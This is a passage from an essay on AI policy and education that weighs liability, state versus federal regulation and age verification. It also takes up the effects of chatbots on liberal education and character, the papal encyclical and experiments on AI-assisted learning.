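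But liability has practical limits. Sharma notes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court, and that AI systems do not reveal what went wrong. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it has too little reason to spend money on safety.

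### Objections from the right

*American Affairs* proposes requiring AI companies to verify users' ages and admit minors only with the consent and supervision of a parent or teacher. A legislature can impose this rule without forecasting or planning the future of AI. The article bases its case mostly on what chatbots do to children's minds and character. It calls fears of mass unemployment and rogue superintelligence too speculative to start with, as Lazanski might also say. Its proposal leaves adults free to make bad choices.

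Even a simple rule can burden some organizations more than others, though. *American Affairs* says that secure age verification is now widely available. But Dickinson reports that when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Neither is an AI company, but a small chatbot developer could easily face the same problem.

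Irreversible harm is a harder problem for Lazanski, because enforcement after the fact depends on being able to put the harm right. A court cannot restore a life, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Defenders of light regulation answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from the diagnostic tools Lazanski expects. This is a good argument against a general pause on AI, but a much weaker one against a rule about a few dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, unless the rule also blocks useful medical research.

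Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and calls himself a classical liberal, has made a similar exception. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* quotes him as opposing "literally almost all AI regulation", but he co-wrote an op-ed supporting guardrails, especially against catastrophic risk.

*Compact* uses Ball's views to raise a further objection, that leaving companies alone may itself produce central control. Many people in the industry, it says, believe they are building a technology that could let one project dominate the world. If they are right, a government that stands back is allowing the kind of "top-down" project that classical liberals oppose. Hayek argued that no central authority could gather and process everything that people separately know. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may change this, and that a company whose AI could do so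 might plan on a scale Hayek thought impossible.

Ball replied that he does not expect a single world power to emerge, and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade people's lives without their consent but turned out well. *Compact*'s objection therefore depends on a forecast, as early regulation does. But Lazanski also relies on a forecast, that AI companies will keep competing. If one of them pulled far ahead, customers could no longer discipline it by leaving.

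### The states and Congress

Law & Liberty returned to regulation in January 2026, after hundreds of AI bills had appeared in state legislatures. In *Artificial Intelligence in the States* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law asks what the Constitution allows states to regulate. He thinks they have a strong constitutional case for protecting their own residents from particular uses of AI, for example by regulating how employers screen applicants or by requiring labels on political deepfakes. He thinks their case is weaker when they regulate how companies train models, because those rules affect the whole country. In Notice & Comment, he writes that no lab can afford 50 separate training runs, one for each state.

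This is a strong argument against a state licensing board, but many state rules do not require a company to build a different model for each state. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models. A company can report to all three states on the same model.

Frazier thinks AI needs some oversight. In an August 2026 abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he says that highly capable models "warrant heightened scrutiny" and that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks. The paper considers an AI counterpart to FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Lazanski would wait because officials know too little, while Frazier looks for better-informed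 overseers.

People who share Hayek's premises also disagree about preemption. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* holds that neither Congress nor the states know enough to decide what AI should become. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* defends state laws because competition between them shows which rules are good and which are bad, an argument close to Hayek's case for markets. CEI's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* calls for Congress to override the states but warns that the federal government rarely does so without adding its own rules. History supports this warning, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

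Counting proposed bills can overstate the burden on developers, because many never pass. Thierer counts more than 1,800 state AI bills, but R Street Institute reports that just over 180 of the more than 1,200 AI measures proposed in 2025 passed, or about 15%.

As of early December 2026, Congress has neither passed a general law on advanced AI nor overridden state AI laws. LawAI notes that the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have spared "generally applicable" state laws, the kind Lazanski prefers. The Senate voted overwhelmingly to remove it, according to Compact's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the task force the department then announced. The department soon joined a case against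 Colorado's AI law, and a court blocked enforcement. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, wrote in June that the governor was expected to sign a narrower replacement. A draft federal framework, the Great American AI Act, appeared the same month with a sponsor from each party. The later FRONTIER Act, also not yet law, would match developers' duties to the risk, according to a favorable account by FAI. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want heavier regulation, but points out that the president, who favors light regulation, could veto any bill.

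## What AI does to education and character

By early 2023 students were already handing in work that ChatGPT had written, so colleges could not wait for Congress or the states to settle what to do about AI. Professors had to decide what their assignments were for, and their decision affects human formation, the shaping of a person's character, judgment and habits by education, work and community. Trepanier thinks AI might push universities to take formation seriously again, while Weichert thinks AI will damage it.

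### Trepanier's case for liberal education

In his Law & Liberty essay, Trepanier expects better models to fix the factual mistakes and flat style that many professors found reassuring in ChatGPT. He also rejects their fallback claim that machines may write but only people can think critically. He argues that writing an essay is a way of solving a problem, just as a calculation is, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, had already done something that took critical and creative thought. He concludes that machines can learn the skill that universities claim to teach, and may soon be able to teach it too.

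He thinks the teachers with the most to lose are those whose courses, such as Fixed Income Securities, Health Assessment and Biochemistry, train students to make numerical assessments, which he thinks AI already does as well as people or better. He cites programs that diagnose disease more accurately than doctors and an AI whose stock picks beat the S&P 500. Employers including Google, IBM and Tesla had also dropped their degree requirements. If students can learn a job online or from an employer, they have little reason to pay a university tens of thousands of dollars to teach it. The university is left with study for its own sake, in which students read literature, history and philosophy to reflect on who they are and what their lives are for.

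Trepanier was largely right about the writing, since few teachers would now rely on a clumsy style to identify a chatbot's work. His argument about which teachers AI will replace, which he bases on what it can do, is weaker. A program that diagnoses pneumonia does not show a nursing student how to find a vein, and hospitals will still want proof that she can. Trepanier also doesn't explain why a machine that can teach biochemistry could not teach Homer. His best answer would be that humanities students have to do the reading and thinking themselves to get anything from it. That is a good reason to keep studying Homer, but it doesn't show that professors will keep their jobs.

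Trepanier's conclusion also assumes that students who no longer need college for a job will still come. So far, some colleges have cut the humanities instead. Jeffrey Bishop and Charles Freiberg, philosophers at Saint Louis University, describe such cuts in Church Life Journal's *From Essay to Disputation*. Marymount University, a Catholic institution in Virginia, eliminated its majors in English, history, philosophy and theology, and said it was preparing students for "in-demand careers". Bishop and Freiberg expect AI to make matters worse, because employers who valued humanities graduates for their clear writing will care less about it once AI does the writing. Trepanier allows that the change he predicts may take a few years or a few generations, so these cuts don't refute him. But they suggest that colleges short of money may drop the humanities well before nursing.

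Trepanier worries that liberal education might survive only for an elite, as in Plato's Academy, while AI trains or replaces everyone else. His own forecast supports this worry. He expects Harvard and Yale to be safe because families will pay for the chance to mix with the children of the elite, but he thinks AI threatens the existence of regional public universities, where students of modest means might otherwise have read Homer. In response, he points to the classical school movement, which puts the humanities at the center of schooling, and to the Great Books program of Robert Hutchins and Mortimer Adler, who thought democracy needed liberal education. Both show that teachers can offer liberal education widely, but not who would pay for it at a struggling college. He also hopes that AI will open higher education to students with dyslexia and other writing difficulties, a benefit he says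 his colleagues had ignored.

One program gives his hope some support. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, Boyd reports on the philosopher Jennifer Frey's Honors College at the University of Tulsa. Frey found that her students almost never used AI to cheat, and thinks this is because they realized that their humanity was at stake in their education. But honors students are a select group, and students rarely tell professors when they cheat. The university has since cut the program back.

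Boyd also quotes an 1894 speech in which Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said that to deny people education is to deny them the means of freedom. Boyd contrasts this with Mark Zuckerberg's remark that people without AI glasses may one day be at a "cognitive disadvantage". Trepanier would side with Douglass, but Douglass gave the speech to celebrate the founding of an industrial school, where the descendants of slaves would learn trades. He evidently saw less difference between preparing for a job and becoming free than Trepanier does.

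### Words and the world

Trepanier quotes McGinnis's remark about words and the world as an example of skepticism about AI writing. The remark probably comes from *What Humanity Adds* (2023), which opens with a faculty meeting about law students' use of ChatGPT. RealClearBooks lists the essay under McGinnis's name on January 27, 2023. Four days later, *This Description was Written by a Human* (2023), in the Canadian magazine C2C Journal, summarized a Law & Liberty essay by McGinnis on the same subject. According to that summary, McGinnis thought AI text had become almost indistinguishable from human writing and urged schools and professions to adapt. He therefore seems an odd choice to represent people who thought AI would never replace human writing.

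He argued that ChatGPT floats on a "vast sea of verbiage" and has no connection to the actual sea. Trepanier answers that people have dealt with AI for years, when they buy airline tickets or visit the doctor. This misses the objection, because a ticketing program can be part of a traveler's life without having any knowledge of travel beyond its data.

Developments since then are a better answer to McGinnis than Trepanier's was. The first ChatGPT learned from text and from people's ratings of its answers, and it could not look anything up. A coding agent of 2026 runs the program it has written and tries again if it fails, so it gets corrections that do not depend on what anyone has written. Boyd describes agents that control computers and robots, and a company, Lila Sciences, that is automating experiments in robot-run laboratories. If an experiment there contradicts a model's prediction,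 the model has learned something from the physical world.

McGinnis's point still holds for experience. A model can describe grief in detail, but there is no good evidence that it has ever grieved, and better instruments would not obviously change that. According to The Daily Eudemon's *AI and the Search for the Human*, a reply to one of his essays, McGinnis settled on morality as the essential human attribute. The reply grants that machines will learn to make moral distinctions from examples but doubts that a robot judge could feel compassion. It also cites the social philosopher Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy, who held that people begin to speak only when they submit to their own words. A chatbot can write a promise, but it has no reputation or friendship to lose by breaking it.

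### Specialization and the desire to know

In *Anti-Human Intelligence*, Weichert argues that modern technology was making people narrower well before AI. People could once do a variety of complex tasks, he writes, but they have become specialized, and civilization has become "increasingly insect-like". He grants that specialization may have raised America's output, but he thinks it has taken away part of people's humanity and that AI will turn them into worker ants for its creators.

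He doesn't explain why a general-purpose chatbot would narrow anyone. An accountant can use one to produce a computer program or a sonnet, both of which are on Heinlein's list. But Heinlein was listing things a person should be *able* to do, and the accountant still cannot program or write verse. AI may let people produce a wider range of work while leaving them less capable without it. "Dependence" would describe this better than "specialization," since a specialist knows at least one thing thoroughly.

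Dependence on AI also raises a question of liberty. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, applies the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has domineering power over them, even if that person never uses it. The essay notes that people on the social network X routinely ask its chatbot, Grok, to verify what others say. Whoever controls Grok could change those answers. Many classical liberals define freedom more narrowly, as the absence of interference. They would reply that nobody has to ask Grok, but that is less convincing for people who have lost the habit of checking things without it.

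Weichert says that Adam Smith warned of the dangers of specialization but does not say where. The passage is almost certainly in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Smith writes that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his understanding and becomes about as stupid and ignorant as a human being can. Weichert has Smith's worry right, but Smith was writing about laborers with repetitive work, the kind that Lomasky expects AI to take over. Smith also did not want to undo the division of labor, which he credits at the start of the book with most of the growth in what workers can produce. His remedy was for the state to help even the poor learn to read, write and keep accounts, and this emphasis on education puts him closer to Trepanier than to Weichert.

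Smith's warning would apply to AI if machines took over the judgment in a job and left a person to approve the results. Boyd's military example is Maven, an American system that uses AI to find targets. News reports suggest that its operators have far too little time to check the information behind each target, and Boyd concludes that the design reduces them to button-pushers.

Weichert also appeals to Aristotle, who begins the *Metaphysics* by saying that all men by nature desire to know. Weichert thinks technology has made mankind less knowledgeable. He offers little evidence for this beyond technology executives who keep their own products from their children, and the view of Steve Jobs of Apple that computers in schools did little for education. Aristotle also weakens Weichert's case a few pages later, where he says that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure,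 and that people sought knowledge for its own sake once they had the necessities of life. A machine that frees people from work could therefore encourage the desire to know if they still had an income, though Weichert doubts they would.

### The encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV considered some of the same questions in May 2026 in his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labor and capital. Richards (2026) explains in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, written for The Daily Signal, that the pope considers technology neither inherently evil nor neutral, since it comes to reflect the people who design, fund, regulate and use it.

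Weichert blames both the technology, which he thinks will replace people because it teaches itself, and the "anti-human" outlook of its makers. The pope's view supports only the complaint about the makers. It also implies that people with better aims could build better AI, which is more hopeful than anything in Weichert's essay.

A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, focuses on the encyclical's economics. It says the pope sees good in private enterprise but fears that profit, competition and efficiency will come to govern social life, and that he warns of AI de-skilling workers. A classical liberal can share the fear about lost skills and still doubt that markets are mainly to blame, since the operators who lose their judgment to Maven work for a government.

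Companionship is a harder case for defenders of the market, because the seller profits from the customer's attachment. Boyd notes that Zuckerberg has suggested chatbots to fill the gap left by friendships that his own platforms arguably helped to erode. Boyd imagines an AI companion telling its user that he has run out of tokens and must pay for a higher tier if he wants more affection. Even a free companion might teach its user bad habits, because he never has to be patient with it or help it.

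### A paper on Homer

Suppose a professor asks her class whether Achilles is right to refuse Agamemnon's gifts in the ninth book of the *Iliad*. One student has read only a summary. He gives the question to a chatbot, reads the five pages it produces, changes a few sentences and hands in the paper. It is clear and accurate, and it gets an A.

Trepanier would probably say that the student never really grappled with Achilles' choice between a long life at home and a short one with lasting fame, and so never had to ask himself which he would prefer. He could not object that the student missed a chance to learn something only humans can do, since he thinks machines can learn to write and reason too. He would also blame the college if all it wanted from the paper was proof of a measurable learning outcome.

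McGinnis might notice that the paper draws on other people's writing about the poem. If morality is the essential human attribute, the student has given up a chance to exercise it by judging for himself a man who lets his comrades die because of an insult. Weichert would see a young man who has become more dependent on a machine and less curious about the world, though a student who skips the *Iliad* may already have lacked curiosity.

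Bishop and Freiberg argue in Church Life Journal that writing an essay forms the habit of reasoning as well as testing it. A student who revises a draft can look at his earlier thoughts from the outside, see where the argument goes wrong and imagine what an opponent would say. A student who has a chatbot write the paper gets none of this practice, even if the paper is good.

Bishop and Freiberg's solution is to have students argue about what the chatbot writes, in a version of the medieval disputation. One student checks the facts in the AI's answer, another attacks it, a third defends it, and a fourth presides. The class then votes on whether the answer is sound. In a class on Homer, students would have to know the poem well enough to catch the chatbot's mistakes. But Bishop and Freiberg admit that the course takes a lot of work and needs small groups, so rich colleges, the ones Trepanier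 already expects to survive, could offer it most easily.

### Two experiments on AI and learning

The Prindle Institute essay calls people's growing reliance on chatbots "deeply troubling", citing an experiment at MIT. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues divided 54 people into three equal groups to write short essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

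The memory result fits the Homer example well, since people who cannot quote their own essays have probably not thought much about them. Weaker brain activity is what we should expect when someone lets a machine do the writing, because they have less to do, and it need not mean lasting harm. In a fourth session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only 18 people came back for that session, too few to say much about lasting effects.

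*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues, reports a larger trial. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that withheld answers and gave hints designed with teachers' help, or with only their books and notes. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the hints did about as well as those who had practiced without it.

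This is awkward for Trepanier, who expects AI to displace teachers in technical subjects like mathematics. The ordinary chatbot made students look better at mathematics than they were, and even the careful version taught them no more than practice with a textbook did. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might well teach better. But a newer model also makes fewer mistakes, so a student who wants to copy has less reason to check its answers.

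The trial also suggests that a chatbot's design matters a great deal. Boyd compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider farther or let him coast, and mentions a "study mode" in which ChatGPT asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. Study mode resembles the version that did no harm in Turkey, but a student at home can leave it whenever he wants the answer, while the Turkish students could not switch off the hints during practice.
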